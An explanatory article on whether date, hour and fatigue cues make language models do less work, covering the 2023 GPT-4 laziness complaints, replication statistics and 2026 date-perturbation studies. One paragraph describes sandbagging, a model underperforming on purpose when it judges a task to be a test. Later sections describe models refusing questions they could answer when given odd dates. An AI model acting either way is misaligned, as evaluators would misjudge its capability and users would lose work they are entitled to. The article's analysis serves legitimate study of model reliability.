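# Do cues about tiredness, mood and time make language models put in less effort?

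## What counts as effort in a language model, and what could lower it?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that continue text. Developers train them on a very large body of human writing, then train them further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. People who are tired, discouraged or about to go on holiday tend to write less, and worse. Since models learn from what people write, a similar cue in a model's input (a December date, a late hour, a remark that the model must be exhausted) might reduce the amount or quality of its work. This idea spread in December 2023, when many ChatGPT users complained that its answers had become lazy. Testing it requires a definition of effort that fits a program and a list of the other things that can make an answer look lazy.

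### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. For each new token, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of the likely tokens. The software then adds that token to the text so far and runs the whole computation again, as Hallie (2026) describes in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, an explainer from Claude's developer, Anthropic. A 200-token answer therefore takes 200 passes through the model.

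A model's context is all the text it receives before it answers, which is usually much more than the user's question. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, every request also includes descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, any open files and a system prompt. A system prompt is a block of instructions and facts that whoever runs the service places before the user's messages, and most users never see it. In March 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* gave the current date as an example of what Claude's apps put in the system prompt at the start of every conversation. By November, that description no longer mentioned the date, and Anthropic published only one of the versions of the prompt for current models, the one that some chats without web search use. So a user who suspects that a model is responding to the date often cannot check whether the date is in the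 context.

The weights, which turn the context into probabilities, are billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and that no request can alter. A body tires because work changes it, but a model that has just answered a million questions applies the same weights to the next one. The weights also stay the same within a long conversation, but the context grows because the app resends the history with every message.

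Anything that looks like fatigue must therefore have another cause. Words in the context can shift the model's predictions toward less thorough work. The service that runs the model can change or break. Training can also teach the model to do less thorough work, by having it imitate tired writers or by rewarding short answers, and the context then brings out that habit. "Simulated fatigue" is a convenient name for output that resembles a tired person's work, and it doesn't imply that the model feels anything or runs out of anything.

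### Measures of effort and their weaknesses

Effort in a language model can only usefully mean the amount of visible work that goes into an answer, although in a person it is also partly a feeling. Researchers measure the length of the answer, the amount of reasoning before it, the steps the model takes (files read, tests run) or the parts it leaves out. Many also measure quality, using an AI judge's rating or accuracy, because a change in the amount of work matters mostly if the result gets worse.

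Length is the easiest to count and the easiest to misread. Suppose a user asks for a Python function that removes repeated names from a list and keeps the rest in order. One answer is:

```python
def unique(names):
    result = []
    for name in names:
        if name not in result:
            result.append(name)
    return result
```

A shorter answer does the same job:

```python
def unique(names):
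    return list(dict.fromkeys(names))
```

For a list of ten names, the two are equally good in practice. For a million different names, the short one is far better, because the long one compares each name with all the names it has already kept, about half a trillion comparisons in total. Replacing the last line with `return list(set(names))` would make the answer even shorter but wrong, because a Python set does not keep the order. A function that contained only the comment "fill in the rest here" would be worse still. Ranking these answers by word count would not show which of them work.

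Reasoning tokens look like a more direct measure of effort. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and services count those tokens separately. OpenAI hides the reasoning from developers who use its API, but it reports and bills for the number of reasoning tokens, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

However, more reasoning does not reliably mean better reasoning. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) sampled 25 answers to each question in four sets of hard mathematics and science questions, using eight combinations of model and setting. They then sorted the answers into five groups by length. The average correlation between length and the share of correct answers was −0.59, so longer reasoning tended to be less accurate. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the direction depended on the setting. Longer answers did better on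 three of the four sets at the low setting but worse on all four at the high setting, where the correlations were between −0.76 and −0.97.

Some of this is probably because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more wrong answers. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pattern on puzzles of graded difficulty. From the easiest puzzles to the hardest, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%, while the tested models' average output rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. Asking a model the same question with and without a cue avoids this problem, because the difficulty stays constant. But if the output is shorter with the cue, the comparison doesn't show whether the missing tokens were useful.

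Chen and colleagues propose a measure of effort that does not depend on length. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction after each layer. Chen and colleagues count a token as "deep-thinking" if the provisional prediction comes close to the final one only in the last 15% of the layers (the last six of 36 in gpt-oss-120b). The share of such tokens correlated with accuracy at 0.69 on average, though the correlation was negative in a few cases, reaching −0.66 for one model on one set. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply it to Claude or to OpenAI's closed models.

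Counting omissions comes closest to what users mean by laziness. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for eight items and got five. When asked for a 1,000-word essay, the model wrote about 326 words. It wrote 988 with an extra system instruction to be exhaustive, so it was able to write a longer essay. The instruction did not help with the list, where the answer went from 299 words to 269. The study used only three prompts and raised the randomness of the output when it added the instruction, so its results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as an estimate of how often models leave things out. Models can also omit work by refusing to do it. *LIFEBench* (2025), a test of whether models keep to a requested length, separates answers that decline a long task outright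 from answers that call the task impractical and then offer a summary or an outline. All such counts require someone to specify a complete answer in advance, which is easy for a numbered list but hard for advice or an open-ended coding job.

An AI judge, meaning a second model that grades the answers, avoids that problem but has others. Ma and Liu had one rate GPT-4o's summaries during a long conversation, and it gave ten out of ten at every point through 140 turns. Scores that are all at the maximum can't show a small decline. They also point to evidence that the automatic graders used in training sometimes reward detail as if it were quality. A judge with that bias would give a shorter answer a lower score even if it was just as good, so a study that reports falls in both length and judged quality may have found only the fall in length.

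Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, is harder to dispute, but it is a coarse measure. A model can do noticeably less work on an easy question and still get it right, and a wrong answer alone does not show whether the model skipped a step or lacked the knowledge.

### Effort settings

Developers now sell effort as a setting. An effort setting is a control that they train into a model so that users can choose how much it reasons. The plainest example is gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt selects one of three levels, and the average length of the reasoning rises with the level. Accuracy usually rises too, by amounts that differ greatly between tests:

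| Model and test (accuracy, %) | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, no tools) | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 47.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU (college-level exams) | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, Tau-Bench Airline (customer service with tools) | 32.0 | 42.6 | 38.0 |

The mathematics score rises by 42 percentage points and the exam score by four. The smaller model does worse on the airline test at high effort than at medium.

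The effort setting may have almost no effect on easy tasks. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran both gpt-oss models at all three levels on arithmetic, logic and everyday causal judgments. On arithmetic, the models used about as many reasoning tokens at the high setting as at the low one. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting works as an upper limit, and that training has largely fixed how much reasoning each problem gets. OpenAI's results on competition mathematics fit that reading if hard problems reach the limit. An experiment on cues that uses only easy questions could therefore miss a real effect, because there is little reasoning to cut.

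Claude has five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's current documentation, *Effort*, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Most Claude models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. Users of the Claude app can choose the level from a menu beside the send button. The setting affects tool use as well as reasoning. In long agent prompts, Haiku 5.5 is more likely at low effort to skip a search, skip a check or stop early, so the setting can deliberately produce the behavior that users call laziness. On Claude Fable 5.2, effort barely changes the length of the reply, which is another reason to distrust length as a measure of effort. OpenAI's levels range from none to max, and the available levels and the default differ by model.

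The effort level is relevant to cues because the service writes it into the prompt, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. Hallie describes it as "one more input the model responds to". A few tokens of context can therefore change how much work a model does on the same task. Ordinary sentences can also do this. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." to get more reasoning and "Answer directly without deliberating." to get less, but warns that the exact wording can matter. The second sentence does not work reliably on Haiku 5.5 or Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's tests, it failed to stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort and above.

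Those sentences mention effort outright, and developers trained the models on the settings themselves. A December date has no such direct link to effort, so it could affect effort only through associations that the model picked up from text. The existence of effort settings shows only that such an influence is possible.

### Capability and performance

A model's capability is what it can do under conditions that bring out its best work, and its performance is what it does on a particular run. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring performance up to capability. With the same weights, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% on AIME 2025 at low effort without tools and 97.9% at high effort with them, so anyone who saw only the lower score would badly underestimate what the model can do.

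Hallie offers programmers a rough way to tell whether a model didn't try hard enough or didn't know enough. If it skipped a file or didn't run the tests, she recommends a higher effort level. If it had all the relevant context, clearly tried and still failed, she recommends a more capable model. Evaluators face the same choice with more at stake, and Anthropic recommends the max level on Fable 5.2 for measuring a model's ceiling. The airline result shows that even the top setting doesn't guarantee a model's best performance. Luck aside, a score shows that a model can do at least this well under some conditions, and better elicitation may raise it.

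### Four causes of a lazy answer

One possible cause of a short or unfinished answer is a cue, which is context that does not change the task but may change how the model does it. "It is 11 p.m. on 23 December" is a cue in a request to debug a program. But "Answer in under 100 words" is an instruction, and a model that follows it is doing what the user asked.

A fault or change in the service can produce the same symptoms. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default effort from high to medium. A bug had kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive. A new line in the system prompt had limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Together with other prompt changes, this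 hurt coding, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop. Users saw none of these causes directly. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation and could not reproduce the problems in its tests. An earlier decline, in August and September 2025, came from three infrastructure bugs (InfoQ, 2025).

A model's answers vary at random because of the way it picks tokens. The same prompt can give a thorough answer once and a thin one the next time, so a single screenshot is weak evidence. If a model gets 60% of questions right, the standard error of its score on 100 independent questions is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 6.9 points, so a fall from 60% to 57% would be indistinguishable from noise. For a gap of that size to reach two standard errors, each condition needs about 2,100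 independent answers, although putting the same questions to the model in both conditions can reduce the number.

Finally, a model could do worse on purpose because a poor result serves some goal. Researchers call this sandbagging when it happens on an evaluation. An experiment can control for differences in the service by running both versions of a prompt on the same model, at the same effort level and over the same hours, and it can account for random variation by repeating each version many times. Neither precaution rules out deliberate underperformance, because a change in the context can also change whether the model treats the task as a test.

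## Does telling a model that it is December make it do less?

The evidence that models do less when told it is December comes mainly from one experiment that a developer posted on X in December 2023. Two much larger studies from 2026 changed only the date in a model's system prompt. They found that the date affects which questions a model gets right, but found no time of year when models in general do worse. Neither study tested the original claim that answers get shorter in December.

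### The complaints about GPT-4

The complaints concerned GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, the technology team at Ximalaya, a Chinese audio company, wrote that they began after OpenAI's developer event on November 6, 2023, when users noticed shorter and less detailed code. That month Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote that informal tests seemed to confirm the reports. He found that GPT-4 still had the knowledge to do a task but told the user to do the work. The trade publication CIO Dive also described simplified answers and outright refusals.

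OpenAI replied in early December, through ChatGPT's account on X, that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the change was not intentional. It also said that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in writing style and in how often they refuse. In a separate post, it said that a problem may affect only some prompts, which makes it hard to find and fix.

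If the model had not changed, the cause may have been something in its context, such as the date in the system prompt, which changes every day. According to the "winter break hypothesis", GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less in December and was imitating them. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested to CIO Dive that the December text in the training data may have been less detailed than the May text, which could produce the same effect even if the model had not learned anything about holidays.

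There were more ordinary explanations too. In July 2023, Zaharia and James Zou of Stanford had reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes got much worse at particular tasks over a few months, with no holiday involved. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* noted that shorter answers save OpenAI money, although the company denied that the change was intentional.

The timing also fits the hypothesis poorly. Users complained in November, before the model could have seen a December date, and the problem apparently outlasted December. On February 4, 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joked that ChatGPT had made a slow start on its New Year's resolutions but "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). The start of the complaints fits better with the November event, where OpenAI announced a new version, GPT-4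 Turbo.

OpenAI responded with another new version, gpt-4-0125-preview. *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), dated January 25, describes it as intended "to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task". OpenAI says that it completes tasks such as code generation more thoroughly but gives no measurements. Even a clear improvement would not have identified the cause, because December had also ended by then.

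### Lynch's experiment

Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the hypothesis by repeatedly sending GPT-4 Turbo the same request for code that performs a machine learning task without using libraries. Lynch collected 477 answers with a system prompt that gave the month as May and 477 with one that gave it as December. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, and a t-test gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. These figures come from Lynch's own summary, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

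A t-test divides the difference between two averages by the standard error of that difference. The p-value is the probability of getting a ratio at least that large if the two prompts really had the same average. Lynch's difference is 212 characters, or 4.9%. With samples of this size, the p-value corresponds to a ratio of about 5.2, so the standard error is 212 / 5.2, or about 41 characters. The spread of individual answers follows from that:

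standard deviation = 41 × √(477 / 2) ≈ 630 characters

The two averages therefore differ by about a third of a standard deviation. If lengths follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen December answer is shorter than a randomly chosen May answer about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 130 to 290 characters, or 3% to 7%.

That effect is small, roughly five lines of Python in an answer of about a hundred, and nobody could notice it from a few conversations. Users had complained about refusals and unfinished tasks, so even if GPT-4 Turbo did write 5% less in December, that would explain little of what they saw. Lynch also does not say in the summary whether the shorter programs worked less well.

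The p-value is so low that random variation between answers is a poor explanation for the difference, although Zaharia told CIO Dive that it was small enough that it "could well just be due to chance". But a t-test cannot rule out other differences between the two sets of runs. Lynch does not say in the summary whether the May and December requests alternated. If all the requests for one month came first, a change in the service between the two batches could have produced the gap.

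### The failed replications

Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, could not reproduce the result. In a post reprinted by Science Times (2023), he wrote that a t-test was the wrong way to compare the lengths of the model's answers because they were not normally distributed. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that he then ran a test suited to such data and found no difference between the months.

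The objection to the t-test is weaker than it sounds, because the test requires the averages to be roughly normal, and averages of hundreds of answers usually are, even when single answers are not. The skewness of an average, which measures how lopsided its distribution is, shrinks with the square root of the sample size. An exponential distribution has a high skewness of 2, but the average of 477 draws from it has a skewness of only 2 / √477, or about 0.09. A few enormous answers could still make the test unreliable, but they are unlikely given a standard deviation of 630 and an average of about 4,200. A test based on ranks would have been a sensible check on Lynch's data, but it probably would not have changed the conclusion, because the p-value was so small.

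The failure to replicate is more important, but how much it counts against the effect depends on how many answers the experiment collected. The table gives the probability that an experiment would find a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05) if the true effect were as large as Lynch measured.

| Answers per date | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|
| 80 | 56% |
| 120 | 74% |
| 240 | 96% |
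| 477 | 99.9% |

Ximalaya Technology Team describes a replication by "another user" that used 80 answers per month and got p ≈ 0.089. An experiment of that size would miss a real effect of this kind almost half the time, so the result is very weak evidence against Lynch. Arawjo wrote "Still can't reproduce at N=240". If that means 240 answers per date, the failure is hard to reconcile with an effect as large as Lynch's. If it means 240 in total, the experiment would miss a real effect about a quarter of the time. TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* mentions one report of a successful reproduction but gives no details.

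### Why one prompt and two dates are not enough

Lynch changed the system prompt and the length of the answers changed, but even a perfect replication would not have shown that December was the cause. Almost any edit to a prompt changes a model's answers somewhat, including edits unrelated to effort. *Can We Count on LLMs?*, a study of GPT-4 on simple tasks such as counting and multiplication, found that seemingly trivial changes in wording could shift accuracy by far more than random sampling would explain. Treating a result for one wording as if it held for all similar wordings is an example of what the study calls the fixed-effect fallacy.

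Even if the season has no effect, each date string might shift the average answer length up or down by some arbitrary amount. If those shifts had a standard deviation of 150 characters, the difference between two dates would have a standard deviation of √2 × 150, or 212 characters, and Lynch's gap would be ordinary. Collecting 10,000 answers per date would make the p-value even smaller, because it would make the averages for those two prompts more precise, but it would not show what would happen with other dates in May and December. As a test of a seasonal effect, the experiment has a sample of only one date from each month and one task.

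The missing control is a comparison unrelated to holidays, such as April against May, or one city against another in the system prompt. If those pairs also differed by about 5%, the December result would not need an explanation specific to December.

### Every date of 2024

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) came much closer to that control in *Dating the Model*, although they were studying whether test results are reproducible rather than laziness. They added a line with the current date to the system prompt and ran nine open models once for every date in 2024. The models ranged from the 4-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 to gpt-oss-120b. An AI check found no test questions whose answers depend on the date. For each model, the researchers then calculated the difference in results between its best and worst dates.

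| Test | Average gap across models | Largest gap | Model with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (college-level exams) | 2.3 pp | 3.5 pp | gpt-oss-120b |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3.8 pp | 6.1 pp | gpt-oss-120b |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.5 pp | 2.5 pp | gpt-oss-120b |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 7.8 pp | 14.4 pp | gpt-oss-120b |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 4.8 pp | 7.3 pp | Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b |
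| WMT (translation from English to Czech) | 1.9 BLEU points | 2.8 BLEU points | gpt-oss-120b |

(BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation.)

The 14-point gap is between the best and worst of 366 dates, and a gap of this kind grows with the number of dates even when none of them is special. If the 366 scores were independent draws from the same bell curve, the highest and lowest would be expected to differ by about 5.9 standard deviations, while two dates picked at random would differ by 1.1 on average. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the best and worst dates are 2.1 points apart, but the figures that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues give for the variation in its scores imply a standard deviation of about 0.5 points.

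The larger gaps on math and code may partly reflect chance. On the three multiple-choice tests, the researchers read off the probability of each answer letter, so randomness plays no part. On the other tests, the models wrote out their answers with their usual degree of randomness, and the researchers fixed the seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. Repeated runs at one date then matched exactly, and the researchers attributed all remaining variation to the date. But a fixed seed only repeats one random draw. Once a new date changes an early token, the rest of the answer can change much as it would with a new seed. The researchers did not try several seeds at the same date, so nobody can tell how much of the 14 points is due to chance.

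The winter break hypothesis requires the date to shift accuracy in a consistent direction, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues checked for this on the multiple-choice tests. For each of the 27 combinations of model and test, they correlated accuracy with how late in the year the date fell. The median correlation was 0.02, with values ranging from −0.40 to 0.53. They also checked whether different models did well on the same dates. Pairs of models were on the same side of their yearly averages on 51% of dates, when chance would give 50%. The figure was also 51% when they compared the same model on two different tests.

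The first of these checks could easily miss a winter effect, because a dip in both January and December, at opposite ends of the calendar year, would produce almost no overall trend. The comparison between models is a better test. If every model's score dropped by two standard deviations throughout December, that alone would make the scores of any two models correlate at about 0.24. The observed correlations between models centered on zero, and the highest of the 108 was 0.25. A shared December dip of that size, about one point on MMLU for Llama 3.1 8B, is therefore very unlikely, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed.

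But on these tests a model answers with a single letter, so it has no chance to put in less effort. A model that wrote shorter code in December could still score as well on multiple-choice questions then as in any other month. On the math and code tests, where effort could differ, the researchers reported how much scores varied but did not analyze the direction of the changes.

Other results from the same study suggest that the date acts like any other small change in the prompt. On MMLU, the standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy across dates was 0.78% of its average. It was also 0.78% across six versions of the system prompt, including "You are a helpful assistant" and no text at all. It was 0.75% across different orders of the answer options and 0.61% across batch sizes (the number of requests that the hardware processes together). Changing the user's stated location had about as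 much effect as changing the date. When the researchers removed the date, every model scored within its range for the year.

The date mostly changed answers when a model was unsure. Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen letter an average probability of 84% on questions where its answer stayed the same all year, but only 42% on questions where the answer changed with the date. Step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the date's effect, and it made Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score vary more. Including five worked examples in the prompt barely reduced the average gap on the multiple-choice tests, from 2.5 to 2.3 points.

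Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested one closed model, GPT-5.1, from December 3 to 9, 2025. They left the system prompt empty, turned off reasoning and relied on OpenAI's servers to insert the real date. Accuracy on GPQA varied by up to 4 points over the week, or about eight of the 198 questions. They ran every test twice on each date and got identical scores, which makes random variation within a day unlikely, but OpenAI could have changed the service between days. Because all seven dates were in December, the test could not detect a difference between seasons.

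### Churn, and how much a score moves by luck

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, removed the effect of random seeds by having six open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, always pick the most likely next token. Repeated runs at one date therefore matched exactly. Each model answered 96 questions from each of four tests: a part of MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval (which checks whether an answer follows instructions such as "use no commas"). The researchers used nine dates between 2024 and 2026, mostly chosen at random, and compared all 36 pairs of dates.

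Their main measure is churn, the share of questions that switch between right and wrong when only the date changes. Median churn across the 24 combinations of model and test was 6.6%, and the highest was 23.7%. Mistral's model had the lowest average churn, at 2.7%, and SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, had the highest, at 15.9%. Overall accuracy usually changed much less than individual answers did, with a median change of 2.3 percentage points between two dates, ignoring direction.

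A simple model of luck accounts for most of that change. Suppose a test has n questions, and each has a probability c of switching when the date changes. A switch is equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Each question then adds −1, 0 or +1 to the number of correct answers. The average contribution is zero and its variance is c, because the squared contribution is 1 with probability c and 0 otherwise. If the questions switch independently, the variances add up to nc. Dividing the total by n to get a score gives

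standard deviation of the change in score = √(nc) / n = √(c / n)

With c = 6.6% and n = 96, the formula gives a standard deviation of √(0.066 / 96), or 2.6 percentage points. For a bell curve, the average size of a change, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 standard deviations. That is 2.1 points here, very close to the observed 2.3. For SmolLM3 on HumanEval, where churn was 20.5%, the formula predicts an average change of 3.7 points, and Zahran and colleagues observed 3.5. If all the switches had gone in one direction, the score would have moved by more than 20 points.

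So the date changes many individual answers, but the gains and losses mostly cancel out. A model that tried less hard on certain dates would lose many more questions than it gained. The data don't rule out a small effect of this kind. With churn of 6.6%, it would take about 2,600 questions for a true difference of one point between two dates to reach two standard errors.

The formula can also account for the larger gaps in the other study. Eight of the nine GSM8K gaps in *Dating the Model* are whole multiples of 1/132, which suggests that the scores came from about 132 of the benchmark's 1,319 problems. If churn is 5% on 132 problems, the change in score between two dates has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the score on any single date has a standard deviation of 1.4 points (smaller by a factor of √2). Over 366 dates, the expected gap between the best and worst scores is 5.9 × 1.4,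 or about 8 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported an average gap of 7.8 points, which could therefore arise even if no date were better or worse than any other.

Changing the date by a single day is enough to cause churn. Zahran and colleagues compared three pairs of consecutive dates, such as November 25 and 26, 2025, whose prompts differed in only one token. Median churn was 4.3%, about the same as when they kept the date and changed the batch size from 32 to 8 (4.2%). When the date changed from February 10 to February 12, 2025, for instance, Llama 3.2 3B went from wrong to right on a short algebra question because it had made an addition error with the first date. Neither date is obviously associated with tiredness or holidays.

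### The month effect in Llama models

One result looks seasonal at first sight. For each of the 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026, Zahran and colleagues calculated how far a model's next-token probabilities moved from those at a reference date. For the two Llama models from Meta, the month explained 41% to 63% of the variation. January dates moved the output of Llama 3.2 3B five times as much as the median date did, December dates moved it about twice as much, and July dates moved it least.

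However, July was also the month of the reference date for those models, and January is as far from July as a month can be. The Llama system prompt also gives December 2023 as the end of the model's knowledge, so the winter months may be special because they are close to that date. The researchers say they cannot separate these explanations without a second reference date. The other models do not show the pattern. The year mattered most for Mistral's model and gpt-oss-20b, and no part of the date stood out for SmolLM3.

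A date can also change the output without making it worse. For each model and test, the researchers measured scores at the six dates that changed the output most. Of the 48 such dates for the Llama models, 40 fell in the middle of December or January. The biggest loss among them was 6.2 points, for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU at December 15, 2024, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The same model scored one point higher on HumanEval at December 18 than in July. On average, it lost a few points at these dates on two of the four tests, MMLU and IFEval, which was more than it lost at random dates. This is the closest result to a winter dip in either study, but it involves one small model, and the larger Llama model did not show it.

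### Dates that make a model refuse

Some dates do make a model do less, for reasons unrelated to holidays. Zahran and colleagues used an automated search to find which of about 3.7 million dates, from the year 0 to 9999, changed the output most. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.5 points lower on MMLU with the date January 17, 3846, and 28.1 points lower on GSM8K with May 1, 1342. Llama 3.2 3B scored about 20 points lower on MMLU and IFEval with dates in 1941 and 1963.

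Most of these losses were refusals. Of the 36 questions that Llama 3.1 8B newly got wrong when the stated year was 3846, an automatic filter flagged 33 as refusals, and some answers cited a mismatch between the stated year and the model's knowledge cutoff. The models largely kept the ability to answer. When the researchers scored Llama 3.2 3B by the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters instead of the text it wrote, its loss on MMLU at the 1941 date shrank from 18.8 points to 5.2. When they changed the stated cutoff to 1900, so that 1941 came after it, the original loss disappeared.

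The year alone does not explain the refusals, because Llama 3.1 8B lost no accuracy when the date was July 14, 3846. The four other models did not refuse test questions when given implausible dates, although their system prompts also state a knowledge cutoff. The refusals show that a date only a few tokens long can stop some models from doing work they are able to do. But finding those dates took a deliberate search, and no date between 2024 and 2026 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of the six models.

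### Answer length and the hour of the day

The original claim was about the length of answers, and neither 2026 study tests it. Zahran and colleagues did measure how much the length of an answer changes between two dates, and found average differences ranging from 5% for Mistral's model to 27% for SmolLM3. These figures are not directly comparable with Lynch's 4.9%, because Lynch averaged over hundreds of answers to one request, while Zahran and colleagues compared single answers. Their figures also leave out the direction of each difference, so they cannot show whether answers are shorter or longer in December than in May. The only direct evidence on that is still Lynch's experiment and the attempts to repeat it, all with a model from 2023.

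Researchers have studied the hour of the day even less. No published experiment appears to compare a model's results on the same tasks when told it is 10 a.m. and when told it is 3 a.m. The closest work is *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), which studies whether language models have any sense of passing time. In some of its tasks, models see misleading timestamps and judge how long a dialogue lasted. Another adds urgent wording to math problems, but urgency is a different cue from lateness because a late hour doesn't imply a need for speed.

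Many models do not receive the time of day. The system prompts of all six models that Zahran and colleagues tested give the full date but not the time. Unless a user or an app adds the time, such a model cannot tell a request at midnight from one at noon. If its answers do get worse at certain hours, the cause must be the requests or the service that runs the model.

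## Do models get worse at certain hours because of how they are served?

A model's answer can depend on both the hour stated in its context, if any, and the hour when the request reaches the provider's servers. If a user types "It is 10 a.m." at 3 a.m., the model's only information about the time is the typed hour, but the servers have their usual 3 a.m. load.

### A three-month test of GPT-4o

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, asked GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, using the same dated version of the model and the same prompt throughout. The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, gives four statements about how long two batteries can light two bulbs, and only one is correct. GPT-4o earned a quarter of a point for each statement it judged correctly. The 6,930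 answers averaged 0.632 points, with a standard deviation of 0.260 and no upward or downward trend.

The researchers averaged each set of ten answers and ran a Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular cycles and measures the strength of each. Six cycles passed the significance threshold, with lengths of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together they accounted for 20.3% of the variance and moved the score by 0.139 points from lowest to highest. Each cycle alone moved it by about 0.015 points either way.

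None of the six is 24 hours long. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that there is a daily rhythm whose strength varies over the week. Multiplying a daily cycle by a weekly one produces cycles at the sum and the difference of their frequencies:

1 + 1/7 = 8/7 cycles per day, or one every 21.0 hours

1 − 1/7 = 6/7 cycles per day, or one every 28.0 hours

The 21-hour cycle fits. The researchers attribute the gap between 28.0 and 30.9 hours to the limited resolution of the analysis. The 9.6-hour cycle is harder to explain, because the closest values the same rule gives for 12-hour and 8-hour rhythms are 11.2 and 8.4 hours.

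The six reported cycles may not be real. The analysis tested about 88 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of passing the threshold by luck, so about four should pass even if the hour has no effect. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass 28% of the time. Random differences between answers also account for almost all of the variation. If time had no effect, averages of ten answers would have a variance of 0.260² / 10, or about 0.0068. The published strengths of the six cycles add up to 0.00139, and if that is 20.3% of the total variance, the total is about 0.0069. Real cycles of the reported size would have raised it to about 0.0080. There could still be a smaller daily rhythm, but these data provide little evidence for one.

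Even if the cycles are real, their cause is unclear. The researchers' prompts contained no date or time. If OpenAI's servers added the date, it would change only once a day, so it could not make morning answers differ from afternoon ones. The lack of a trend makes a gradual change in the model less likely, but outsiders cannot check that the same weights ran on the same kind of hardware at every hour. Tschisgale and Wulff favor server load as the explanation. Demand peaks in working hours, and a busy provider might shorten prompts or send requests to a compressed version of the model. They did not test this, and recommend comparing the results with those from a model running on private hardware.

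A smaller experiment found no sign of a load effect. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 with one prompt over five days, including a weekend. Responses came faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people used the service, but the average results stayed about the same. Five days are too few to rule out a small difference.

### How a busy server can change an answer

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how server load can unintentionally affect a model's answer. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly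 changes the probabilities of the next token. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

The effect on a single answer can be large. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, with the models always picking the most likely token. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning, accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations, or less than three of the 30 problems. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reasons much less, the figures were 1.7 points and 211 tokens.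 With 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, the variation on this test disappeared for all four models.

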